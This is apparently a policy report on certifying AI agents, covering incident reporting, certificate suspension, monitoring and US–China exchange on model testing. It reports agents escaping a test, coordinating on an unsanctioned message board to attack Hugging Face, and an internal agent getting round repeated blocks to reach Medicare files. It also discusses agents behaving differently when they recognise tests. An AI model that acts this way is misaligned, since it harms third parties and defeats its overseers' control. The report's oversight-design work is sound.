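| New attack | A researcher hides instructions in a software licence and the agent obeys them | Outsiders | Every agent that reads such files |

A certifier can require developers by contract to give notice before they add a tool or loosen a filter. New attacks come without notice, and the publication of one could cast doubt on every certificate that relied on the same test. If better elicitation reveals a capability that the original test missed, the agent hasn't changed, so the certificate was already wrong when it was issued, and the certifier has to admit this to everyone who relied on it.

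Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They add that financial auditors have thresholds for what counts as a material change, but nobody has agreed how much an AI system must change before it needs a new certificate.

A scheme could start with a short test after every reported change, for example the 59 runs that can rule out a failure rate of 5%. If the change had raised the rate to 2%, twice the limit, the short test would detect the problem 70% of the time. A short test with no failures would therefore justify leaving the certificate in place for a few weeks until the laboratory could do the full 299 runs.

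### A calendar for the exchange

The regular exchanges that the Cabinet Office announced with Canada in October 2026 have no set interval. A rolling exchange that supported certificates would need a calendar, perhaps like this one:

| Interval | What the institutes do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | Report broken, leaked or outdated tasks and propose replacements | An updated set of tasks |
| Every three months | Review settings, token budgets and grading rules | A numbered version of the method |
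| Every six months | Hold a round of proficiency tests and send staff to a partner for two weeks | Scores, and a list of differences in practice |
| Yearly | Divide the coming year's evaluations and review how long certificates last | A work plan |

Monthly reviews of the method would be too frequent, because a full evaluation can take more than a month and the rules would change while it was under way. When the institutes adopt a new version of the method, each should run the old and new versions on the same open model. Otherwise, if the next commercial model scores ten points higher, nobody will know how much of the gain comes from the model and how much from the change in method.

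The staff visits are meant to find differences that no report mentions. A visitor might notice that the hosts restart a run whenever the agent stalls, while the visitor's own institute counts a stall as a failure. A two-week visit should also be easier to arrange than a secondment.

### Retesting, suspension and withdrawal

Scheduled meetings are enough for gradual change, but some events need a response before the next one. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in a developer's case that a system is safe for national security. Under the proposed regime, the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency could then coordinate emergency containment.

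The definition suits certification well if "certificate" replaces "national security case". What triggers a report then depends on what the certificate claims. If it claims that an agent stays out of forbidden systems, a break-in triggers a report even if it does no damage. But the definition is very broad. Almost every new paper on attacking language models weakens some claim a little, and Brundage and colleagues caution auditors against overreacting to changes. The duty to report should therefore be broad, but the rule for suspending a certificate should be narrower. Only the 24-hour limit in the table comes from the proposal, and the other deadlines are invented.

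| Event | Who reports it, and when | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| New tool or weaker safeguard | Developer, ten working days ahead | Does not cover the changed agent until it passes a short test |
| Break-in by any of the developer's models, including internal ones | Developer, within 24 hours of discovery | Suspended if the certified agent may share the fault |
| New attack or better elicitation | Any institute, within two working days | Suspended once an institute reproduces the failure |
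| Fault in the test | Any institute, within two working days | A warning on every certificate that used this version of the method |
| Developer withholds logs without good reason | Auditor, at once | Suspended |

A certificate might expire after six months even if no event triggers it, which limits the damage from changes that everybody has missed. A suspension means that buyers should not put the agent to new uses while the certifier investigates. It should have its own time limit, say 30 days, so that a developer can't leave an awkward question open for a year. The certifier withdraws the certificate if the claim turns out to be false or if the developer misled the testers. A hospital can ask for a new test when a certificate expires, but it should probably disconnect the agent the day it learns that the certificate has been withdrawn.

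Brundage and colleagues call a similar idea live certification. The certifier records the assumptions behind each certificate and flags or downgrades the certificate when one fails. They cite aviation, where an organisation must apply to amend its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. But aviation firms change more slowly than AI developers, and their regulators know better which changes matter.

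Quick suspension could also discourage reporting. A developer that loses its certificate soon after reporting a break-in may look less hard for the next one. The certifier could offer a prompt retest to developers that report their own failures and withdraw the certificates of those that conceal them.

### A common register

Buyers and foreign regulators need one place to look up a certificate's status. An invented entry for the coding agent might read:

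| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Object | Version 4.2, standard tools and safeguards |
| Claim | Breaks in on fewer than 1% of tasks |
| Result | 0 break-ins in 299 runs |
| Laboratory and dates | Canadian institute, 3–21 May 2027 |
| Method | Coding agents, version 2.3 |
| Other attempts | One, stopped on the second day by a network fault |
| Status | Suspended on 14 June 2027 after a new attack |
| Expiry | 21 November 2027 |

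The method version may be the most useful field in the register. If Australian testers find that a task in version 2.3 refers to a file that doesn't exist, every member can find the affected certificates in minutes. Without the register, the Australians would have to write to all their partners and hope that each kept good records.

Brundage and colleagues propose a public tracker showing each company's safety policies, the rules that apply to it, its lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. This would complement a register organised by model version, because a buyer could go from the certificate for version 4.2 to the latest findings about the company that made it. Each secret test should also have an entry giving at least the date, the laboratory and the method version, so that other countries know it took place.

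### A year's work for four institutes

Suppose five developers each make six major releases a year, which gives 30 models to evaluate in full. Four institutes that divide the models between them and repeat one in five as a check would run 36 evaluations, or nine each, compared with 120, or 30 each, if every institute tested every model.

This estimate of where staff and computing power run out assumes that each institute has two teams, that a full evaluation takes one team six weeks, and that a team works 46 weeks a year. It also assumes that the evaluation includes ten tests as expensive as Britain's hardest cyber test in 2026, each run 60 times at $429 a run.

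| For each institute | Shared, with one in five repeated | Everyone tests everything |
|---|---|---|
| Full evaluations | 9 | 30 |
| Weeks of team time, out of 92 | 54 | 180 |
| Cost of model use | $2.3 million | $7.7 million |

Testing everything would take almost twice each institute's staff time. Model use alone would cost more than three-quarters of the American institute's $10 million budget, unless developers waived the charge.

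Sharing leaves each institute 38 weeks for everything else. Suppose half the models are still on sale when their certificates expire after six months, and each renewal takes two weeks. Renewals would then take about seven and a half weeks per institute. There would be about 22 valid certificates at any time, so if a new attack required a week's work on each, every institute would spend five to six weeks on it. The institutes could handle about five such attacks a year if their staff did no research.

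Releases also come in clusters. If all five developers released a model in the same fortnight, the four institutes could share the five evaluations and one repeat among their eight teams and finish in six weeks. Each institute would need 18 weeks to test all five models with its own two teams. At Anthropic's pace in the summer of 2026, a developer would have released four more models by the end of those 18 weeks.

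Sharing the work between institutes would also fail at that pace. Five developers with 13 releases each would produce 65 models, and each institute would need about 117 weeks of team time to evaluate its share. The institutes would have to reserve full evaluations for models that did much better on a short automated test or had new tools, and they would sometimes choose the wrong models.

The plan has other weak points. If the institutes choose the six repeats at random from all 30 evaluations, any one institute has about a 15% chance of going a year without a check, so they should choose at least one from each institute's share. An institute may also lose access to models, as Britain's partly did in September 2026. The other three would then have 12 evaluations each, or 72 weeks of work, which they could still manage.

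Staff numbers are harder to increase. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Australia plans a new law under which its AI Safety Institute would assess models independently. Prins Ralson, who heads the country's main association of technology workers, asked in response, "Where are those people in the plan?"

### Two incidents, and when an alarm would have sounded

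Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show how notification rules might work in practice. In the first, in July, OpenAI agents that had escaped a test attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from 9 to 13 July, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*. METR and Redwood Research found in an independent assessment that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

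In the other incident, OpenAI researchers had asked an internal agent to study public spending on medicine, and it entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* reports that the agent got round repeated blocks and reached non-public files on 18 June. OpenAI told the Australian government about it on 10 September.

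| Possible trigger | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Change to a certified version | Never | Never |
| At least 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Never | Never |
| Alarm in OpenAI's own logs | 9 July or earlier | 18 June |
| Report from the victim | 16 July | Never |
| 24 hours after OpenAI discovered the cause | 21 July | 13 August at the latest |

The dates for alarms assume that OpenAI had software able to recognise the behaviour.

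Rules that cover only certified products would not have applied to either case, because both agents were internal and not for sale. The Medicare agent also lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. A certifier that wants to hear about such events has to require the developer to report on all its models as a condition of certifying any.

A threshold based on harm would also have failed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, the damage from the summer's escapes appeared limited. Australian officials rated the Medicare breach "low" in impact, and OpenAI found no sign that its agent had seen patients' records. But a certifier would care more about how the agent behaved when a website blocked it than about what it found there.

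#### Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A 24-hour rule would have required OpenAI to tell the institutes by 21 July, five days after the attack became public. A victim's report should therefore count as a trigger even when nobody knows whose agents were responsible. The institutes could then ask every developer in the scheme to search its logs and reply within a day.

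An alarm at OpenAI might have prevented the attack. The company said in its report, published on 26 August, that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Monitoring software could look for events like hundreds of agents using a message board that nobody had set up for them.

#### Medicare

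Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. The agent got in early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company's email reached Australia at 2.42am on 10 September, 83 days after the breach by Australian dates. The more common figure of 84 days counts from the American date of the breach.

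Up to 54 of those 83 days passed before OpenAI knew what had happened, and at least 29 more before it told anyone in Australia. A 24-hour rule would have removed most of the second delay but would not have shortened the first. A deadline that starts at discovery can even reward a developer for not looking for incidents. A second rule should limit how long logs may go unchecked, perhaps to a week for agents with internet access.

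The Australian government then lost more time. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first saw the email in a daily check almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the flaw on 19 September, nine days after the email, when an adviser to the minister asked whether anybody had told the institute. Each institute in a rolling exchange should have a contact point that is staffed day and night, and developers should write to it as well as to the victim.

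Notice by 13 August could have helped testers in other countries. The British institute tested GPT-6 Astra in the last week of August, so it could have added research tasks in which websites refuse the agent access. It wouldn't have needed to know whether the internal agent was related to GPT-6 Astra, because the behaviour was worth testing for either way.

#### What the developer and Australia changed

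On 16 September, six days after the email, OpenAI published a voluntary reporting policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which lets any employee flag a case. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but sets no fixed limit for complex ones. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have counted as complex, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

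Cases that affect outsiders therefore have the vaguest deadline, though OpenAI does intend to publish an initial notice of them as soon as possible. Delaying publication is reasonable because details of an open flaw would help other attackers, but that doesn't justify delaying a confidential warning. Victims may also oppose publication. The security chief of the agency that runs Medicare, for example, planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without the agency's agreement. A scheme could require a private notice to the institutes within 24 hours and a public entry once the victim has fixed the flaw or after 30 days, whichever comes first.

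On 10 November, Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one of them, to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no duty and sets no start date. The planned law would punish companies that don't "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents. Unless the law sets a deadline in hours, a company could argue that 29 days was rapid for such a large review.

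### The scientists' incident registry

On 13 October 2026, scientists published an open letter calling for an international body to keep a registry of such incidents. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reports 463 signatories from 34 countries, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn* reports that the two co-leaders of the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme also signed.

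The scientists want organisations to keep models with strong hacking skills off outside networks by default, until the new body has set standards for connecting them safely. Developers would have to report every security incident in which a model escaped containment, and the reports would eventually become public. According to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already suggested an international "technology stability board" that would include incident reporting.

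A register of certificates shows how a model did in tests, and the incident registry would add what it did afterwards. If both used the same version numbers, a certifier could see that a model with a clean certificate was related to one that broke into a company in July. The registry would also help researchers find faults that several developers share. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, did not sign and attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures. If he is right, a registry would be at least as useful, since engineers can correct a mistake more easily once they know that others have made it.

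As proposed, though, the registry might have missed the Medicare breach. The agent needed the internet for its research, so OpenAI could have argued that the agent only misused a permitted connection and never escaped containment. A duty to report any unauthorised access would cover such cases. The three recommendations also set no deadline, and "eventually" is too vague for a certifier who has to decide this week whether to suspend a certificate.

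### Continuous monitoring and periodic audit

Instead of waiting for reports, a certifier could also test the coding agent every day, for example by running 20 of the test tasks through an ordinary customer account. If a change by the developer raised the failure rate to 5%, the certifier would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one break-in within three days. If the rate rose to only 1%, the same chance would take 15 days. Both are much faster than an annual visit.

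Constant testing also produces false alarms. An agent that breaks in on 0.1% of tasks is ten times better than the certificate requires, but in 7,300 runs a year it would still break in about seven times. If the certifier suspended the certificate after every break-in, this agent would lose it about every other month. The certifier could divide the year into five-day blocks and suspend the certificate only if there were at least two break-ins in the same block. A false alarm would then occur about once in three years, and the certifier would still have about a 96% chance of detecting a 5% failure rate in each block.

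Monitoring has more serious weaknesses than false alarms. The developer might recognise the certifier's account and give it a better-behaved version, or the agent might recognise the test tasks and behave differently. Watching real customers' logs would avoid both problems but expose their work to an outsider. Neither method would reveal that a manager had overruled the safety staff, or that the company was using a more dangerous model internally. An auditor has to learn such things from interviews and records.

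An auditor who reads a sample of logs is unlikely to find a rare event. A random sample of 10,000 logs from a billion runs would have had a 0.001% chance of including the one from the Medicare portal. Only software that searches every log could have found it in June, and the auditor's job would be to check that the developer runs such software and acts on its warnings.

Brundage and colleagues recommend more frequent checks for things that change faster. Governance, safety culture and security would get a thorough audit once or twice a year, releases and incidents would get a review when they happen, and software would monitor settings and behaviour continuously. This division is sensible, but continuous access is part of what makes their two highest assurance levels so expensive. The 20 daily runs and a log search by the developer would be a much cheaper start, and neither requires giving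 an outsider permanent access to the developer's systems.

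## Technical exchange between the United States and China

OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia, a close American ally, that one of its agents had broken into a Medicare portal. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, the company might not have known whom to contact, and Chinese officials might have mistaken the break-in for an attack by the US government. Most of the leading developers are based in the United States or China, but China is not a member of the International Network, so the two countries have to begin technical exchange almost from nothing.

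The presidents of the United States and China met three times in 2026 and agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Later, in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare how they test models before release. Of these ideas, the comparison is the most directly relevant to certification, but it has less support than the other two.

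### Three summits, two accounts

According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), the United States and China recognised the need for formal talks on AI in November 2023 and held the first round in Geneva in May 2024, with modest results. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached before the new dialogue.

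The table keeps the two governments' accounts of the 2026 summits apart, because they differ.

| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | No mention of AI in the fact sheet; Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices | A dialogue on AI between the two governments |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with the next exchange by November, and an incident channel | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" with the next exchange in November, and an incident channel |
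| Shenzhen, November | Spoken remarks about "joint guardrails" and human control of military decisions | More communication on AI safety risks, and AI to stay under human control |

#### May

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers 200 Boeing aircraft and more than 400 beef plants but does not mention AI. News of an AI dialogue came from Beijing. Zhu (2026), in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, reported that the presidents had agreed their governments would hold talks on AI.

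Bessent described something narrower to CNBC, a protocol on best practices that the two countries would set up so that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). He also said the talks were possible only because the United States was ahead. AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* reports that, in the same interview, he spoke of putting American practices and values into the models' safeguards and then rolling those out to the world. That sounds more like exporting a method than exchanging one, and Chinese testers would have little reason to join on those terms.

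#### September

Officials prepared for the second summit at economic talks the weekend before. Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) described a proposed system for flagging AI incidents that threaten national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive, a standard diplomatic formula that reveals little.

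The two governments then published nearly matching sentences, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. Both governments announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text still refers to AI.

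The name hardly matters, but technical exchange would require agreement on terms that are much harder to settle. In July Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the first meeting to try to settle basic terms such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Neither of the September sentences settles those terms.

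President Trump set a limit on the exchange as soon as the summit ended. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that the United States led by at least a year and that "I'm not looking to open it up". A week later, Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, still described the notification system as something the United States would propose. The September agreement apparently established that there would be a channel but settled little about how it would work.

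#### November

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the exchange on 10 November, in a speech in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his prepared remarks, in which he said he expected the two countries to share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before their release. His other two aims were to keep human judgment in command of the technology and to set up a direct channel for alerts.

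The leaders met in Shenzhen nine days later. In the Chinese account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks. The account does not mention testing. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that, according to Beijing, both sides also promised greater cooperation on AI.

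The US account came mostly from interviews and a press conference. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that AI should never take major military actions autonomously, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. In the same week, though, the two leaders and Russia's president signed off on a written declaration about nuclear risks.

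On the day of Bessent's interview, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

The exchange of testing practices rests on one sentence in an American speech, which only states an expectation. Beijing has not contradicted that sentence, but is not known to have repeated it. It is unclear whether the dialogue held its promised November session, or whether the two governments counted the presidents' conversation as that session. The leaders were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

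### An incident channel without a definition of an incident

Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an incident would mean a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

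The American descriptions differ on which incidents would qualify. The September proposal concerned threats to national security. In November, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), Bessent spoke of each country alerting the other to serious incidents involving its own models. A break-in like the one at Medicare, which Australian officials rated low in impact, might not qualify under either description, although a certifier would want to know about it.

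Misunderstanding is the main danger the channel could reduce. According to a paper from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, a government could easily misread a cyber incident involving AI as deliberate escalation. The researcher Christopher LaRoche likewise wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

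A message alone may not be enough. Suppose an American agent enters the network of a Chinese power company, and Beijing at first considers an accident and an attack equally likely. Suppose also that Washington would report nine accidents out of ten through the channel, but would falsely report an accident in three attacks out of ten. (All these numbers are invented.) If a message arrives, the chance of an attack falls from 50% to

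0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 25%.

If no message arrives, the chance rises to 0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 88%. The channel would therefore make silence look suspicious, even though there can be an innocent reason for it. OpenAI may have taken weeks to notice the Medicare breach, and Washington can't report an accident before anyone notices it. A channel between governments works well only if developers on both sides search their logs quickly.

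The 25% also depends on Beijing believing that Washington would seldom lie. If Beijing expected a false report in nine attacks out of ten, it would learn nothing from a message. A more convincing message would include details that the victim can compare with its own records, such as the addresses the agent used, the times of its commands and when the company stopped it. The two sides would need to agree on the format before an emergency, and testers who already work with such logs could help write it.

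### Who would do the work

| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Lead the talks | Treasury Secretary Bessent | Vice Premier He Lifeng |
| Test models | CAISSI | Several institutes, some of them in the China AI Safety and Development Association |
| Write technical standards | NIST, with industry | TC260 |
| Restrict a model | Commerce Department, through export controls | Cyberspace Administration of China |

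Bessent and He are used to negotiating about trade and have access to their presidents, but neither runs a laboratory. CAISI, the American testing centre, belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary has differed with Bessent over how many chips to sell to China. The White House's cyber director, whose office had asked companies to keep new models from the British, lost the job in November, according to KJZZ. A Chinese official trying to arrange an exchange of test methods would have to work out which of these offices can carry out what it agrees to.

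CAISI has the skills for technical exchange with China, but its mandate makes that exchange awkward. It must secure American dominance of international standards, and it treats Chinese models as a subject of investigation. In 2025 it published an evaluation of models from China's DeepSeek. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The result was useful to buyers, and anyone with the published weights could try to reproduce it. But Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented it as a warning against relying on foreign AI, which will probably make Chinese testers wary when an American colleague proposes a joint study.

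China's closest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in public at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry. Some of its members have good technical staff, but the association itself mainly represents Chinese research abroad. It is not a regulator, has no known power to demand a model from a developer, and can't promise that a ministry will accept a foreign result.

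The Foreign Ministry led for China in the earlier talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* lists the science and industry ministries, the planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration as supporting agencies. It also reports that Beijing treated the talks as one way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

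That difference was visible in Geneva, where, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Those teams could discuss principles but couldn't compare scoring rules. To do that, the next session would need testers on both sides and someone senior enough to let them answer questions.

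### A Chinese test with a pass mark

China has a common testing specification with numerical pass marks, which the American and European rules lack. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration runs the system.

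The details come from TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity. Its 2024 specification for generative AI services, which later became the basis of a national standard, asks for three tests:

1. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
2. Testers draw at least 300 questions that the model should refuse. It must refuse at least 95% of them.
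3. Testers draw at least 300 harmless questions, some of them on sensitive subjects. The model may refuse no more than 5%.

The third test is a good idea for any country, because a model that refuses everything would pass the second. For a similar reason, the International Network counted the refusal of an innocent task as a failure in its agent exercise.

But the pass marks do not suit the hazards that worry American testers most. Many of the 31 risks concern content that Chinese law forbids, including political content, and others concern discrimination, privacy and commercial secrets. A 90% pass mark may be tolerable for a chatbot's answers, but it would allow the coding agent in the earlier examples a break-in on one task in ten. Each company also writes its own questions, so two companies' scores of 92% may not be comparable.

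The rules also exempt any model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China. The filing system would therefore not cover an internal agent like those behind the American incidents of 2026, or an open Chinese model running on a server in the United States.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, now in version 3.0, covers a wider range of dangers, but it is voluntary. Version 2.0, from 2025, already covered loss of human control and help in making nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Following the framework's advice doesn't produce a result that an outsider can check.

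China's binding rules therefore set numerical pass marks but mostly concern content, while the voluntary part of its system covers catastrophic risks without a comparable pass mark. American rules are almost the reverse, since the state laws start from catastrophic risk and let each developer write its own framework. Neither country could sensibly accept the other's compliance decision as its own. Each could still learn from how the other draws its samples, and a Chinese laboratory that can run a random test of 1,000 questions could also run one designed for coding agents.

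### Arguments about exchange between rivals

Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, doubts that Beijing negotiates about AI in good faith. If he is right, China could use the dialogue to learn what American testers know or to press for weaker chip controls, while giving nothing reliable in return. Trump voiced a related suspicion in September, when he said the Chinese wanted to stop American progress.

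Some in China are suspicious too. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist who thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Bessent has said much the same. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips, and two Chinese ministries objected.

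Bad faith would ruin an exchange that depends on promises, but some exchanges let each side check the other's results. Suppose a Chinese institute reports that a downloadable model breaks into forbidden systems on 2% of tasks, and an American institute repeats the test and finds 10%. With 320 independent runs each, the gap would be more than four standard errors, so chance would be a poor explanation. The Americans would have used some computing power and learned, without having to trust anyone, that either the methods differ or the Chinese report was unreliable. But a rival could behave well in this low-stakes exchange and cheat later when the stakes are higher, so a good record on public models wouldn't justify handing over secret ones.

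The Asia Society objects that neither government has a body able to carry out an agreement, and the history supports this. The Geneva channel did not survive the change of government in Washington, mainly because of how the US side had staffed it. CAISSI's small budget makes another commitment difficult, and the Chinese association would have to ask its members and several ministries for almost everything. The new dialogue also relies heavily on the two presidents. Guo Shan, an economist quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, thinks Trump has less room to deliver on his promises since his party lost the midterm elections.

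A small exchange could partly get around this. Two laboratories could agree to test one model every three months without a treaty or a new agency. They would need only a few staff, a shared document and permission to talk. But if the permission came only from Bessent and He, it could lapse if either of them left office, so each laboratory would need its own written mandate.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, favours parallel work with limited sharing, and Brookings takes a similar position. Each country would make its own models safer for its own reasons and tell the other a little of what it had learned. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Parallel work suits two governments that distrust each other, and it would continue if the dialogue collapsed. It is not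 enough for certification, because two testing systems that never compare results can diverge without anybody noticing.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, goes further in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), arguing for practical cooperation alongside competition. She regards a sweeping framework as unrealistic and prefers narrow subjects on which the two countries clearly share a risk. Her suggestions include technical exchange on safety evaluations, work on common terms, and joint exercises for an AI emergency. Of all the positions, hers is the closest to what certification would need at first. It also fits Bessent's sentence about testing, so interest in the idea is not confined to academics.

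A paper from the Center for International Security and Strategy describes a supplementary role for unofficial talks, in which scholars, think tanks and retired officers keep discussing risks and build agreement that official talks can later use. These talks could settle definitions and outline a test protocol, but they can't authorise a government laboratory to share its logs.

An essay in Tech Policy Press proposes that certification apply to all models, including open Chinese ones. Much of this would not require the Chinese government's cooperation. A laboratory in Ottawa can download an open Chinese model, test it and publish the result, as CAISSI did with DeepSeek. Holding American models to the same tests and limits would also answer the charge that certification is a disguised trade barrier.

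Open models complicate what a certificate covers. Anyone can retrain a copy to remove its refusals, so a finding that the original refuses to help with weapons is little evidence of how the copies will behave. A certificate could name one exact file and the company that hosts it. A separate report could describe what the model can do without its safeguards, since some users will remove them. The Chinese developer could still help by explaining how it trained the model and what it had already found, which is a reason to talk to Beijing even if the scheme doesn't strictly need Beijing's consent.

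### What the two countries could exchange

| Exchange | Use for certification | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Both sides can name the same model, hazard and failure | Almost nothing |
| Reporting formats | A foreign reader can find the version, settings, runs and failures | Little, if a laboratory may leave fields blank |
| Results on public models | Shows whether two laboratories agree | Little, though a surprising result may reveal a tester's skill |
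| Test methods | Makes results comparable | Nothing much in statistics, a good deal in elicitation |
| Dangerous test items | Lets a partner judge a secret test | Recipes, attack techniques and training material |
| Unreleased models | Allows a foreign test before release | Capabilities, release plans and possibly the model itself |

The two sides would need a shared vocabulary to translate requirements accurately. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an American could read a Chinese "safety assessment" as a study of accidents when it was mainly about forbidden content or network defence. For the coding agent, the two sides would have to agree on whether scanning a forbidden server counts as entering it. A list of 30 terms with worked examples would take little effort to write and would also help the people who answer the incident line.

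A common reporting format would come next. Each country could use it for its own tests and choose which reports to send the other. The format should include a way to mark a field as withheld, because a reader may otherwise assume that a missing token limit was left out carelessly. A laboratory can report that it saw no failures in 299 runs under the stated conditions without revealing any secrets.

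**Results on public models** would provide the first real evidence of whether exchange works. American and Chinese testers could each run the same ordinary coding tasks on one open model from each country, then compare scores and logs. Neither side would learn anything about the other's private models. The first round should exclude biological weapons and real attack tools, because criminals could use published scores for dangerous abilities to choose which model to download.

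**Test methods** are the hardest area in which to decide what to share. Rules for counting abandoned runs, drawing random samples or calculating error margins help both countries without giving either an advantage. But the prompts and tools that elicit a model's best hacking performance also show how to use it for hacking. Better prompts made a clear difference even on the simple reading test in the International Network's pilot, and they could be much more valuable in an attack. The two sides could instead agree on a fixed amount of elicitation effort and keep their prompts private. Their results would be less comparable, but a certifier would at least know that both had tried about equally hard.

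The two governments should not exchange dangerous test items. Some could reveal recipes for causing harm, and a realistic test with automatic scoring can also be used to train a model. A developer can let the model attempt the tasks thousands of times and reward each success. A copy of Britain's Zero Energy network would save a rival's developers months of work and might help them train a model that is better at attacking networks. The two governments could tell each other which broad hazards they test for, though even that would reveal something about what they fear.

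Neither country can expect to test the other's unreleased models. The United States made Britain wait for new models in September 2026, and it is unlikely to offer China more than it offered an ally. China would have similar reasons to refuse access to its own models. Running the tests remotely on the developer's servers would protect the weights better than sending a copy, but the tester would still see what the model could do and roughly when it would go on sale. The new American limits on remote access to chips could also complicate remote testing.

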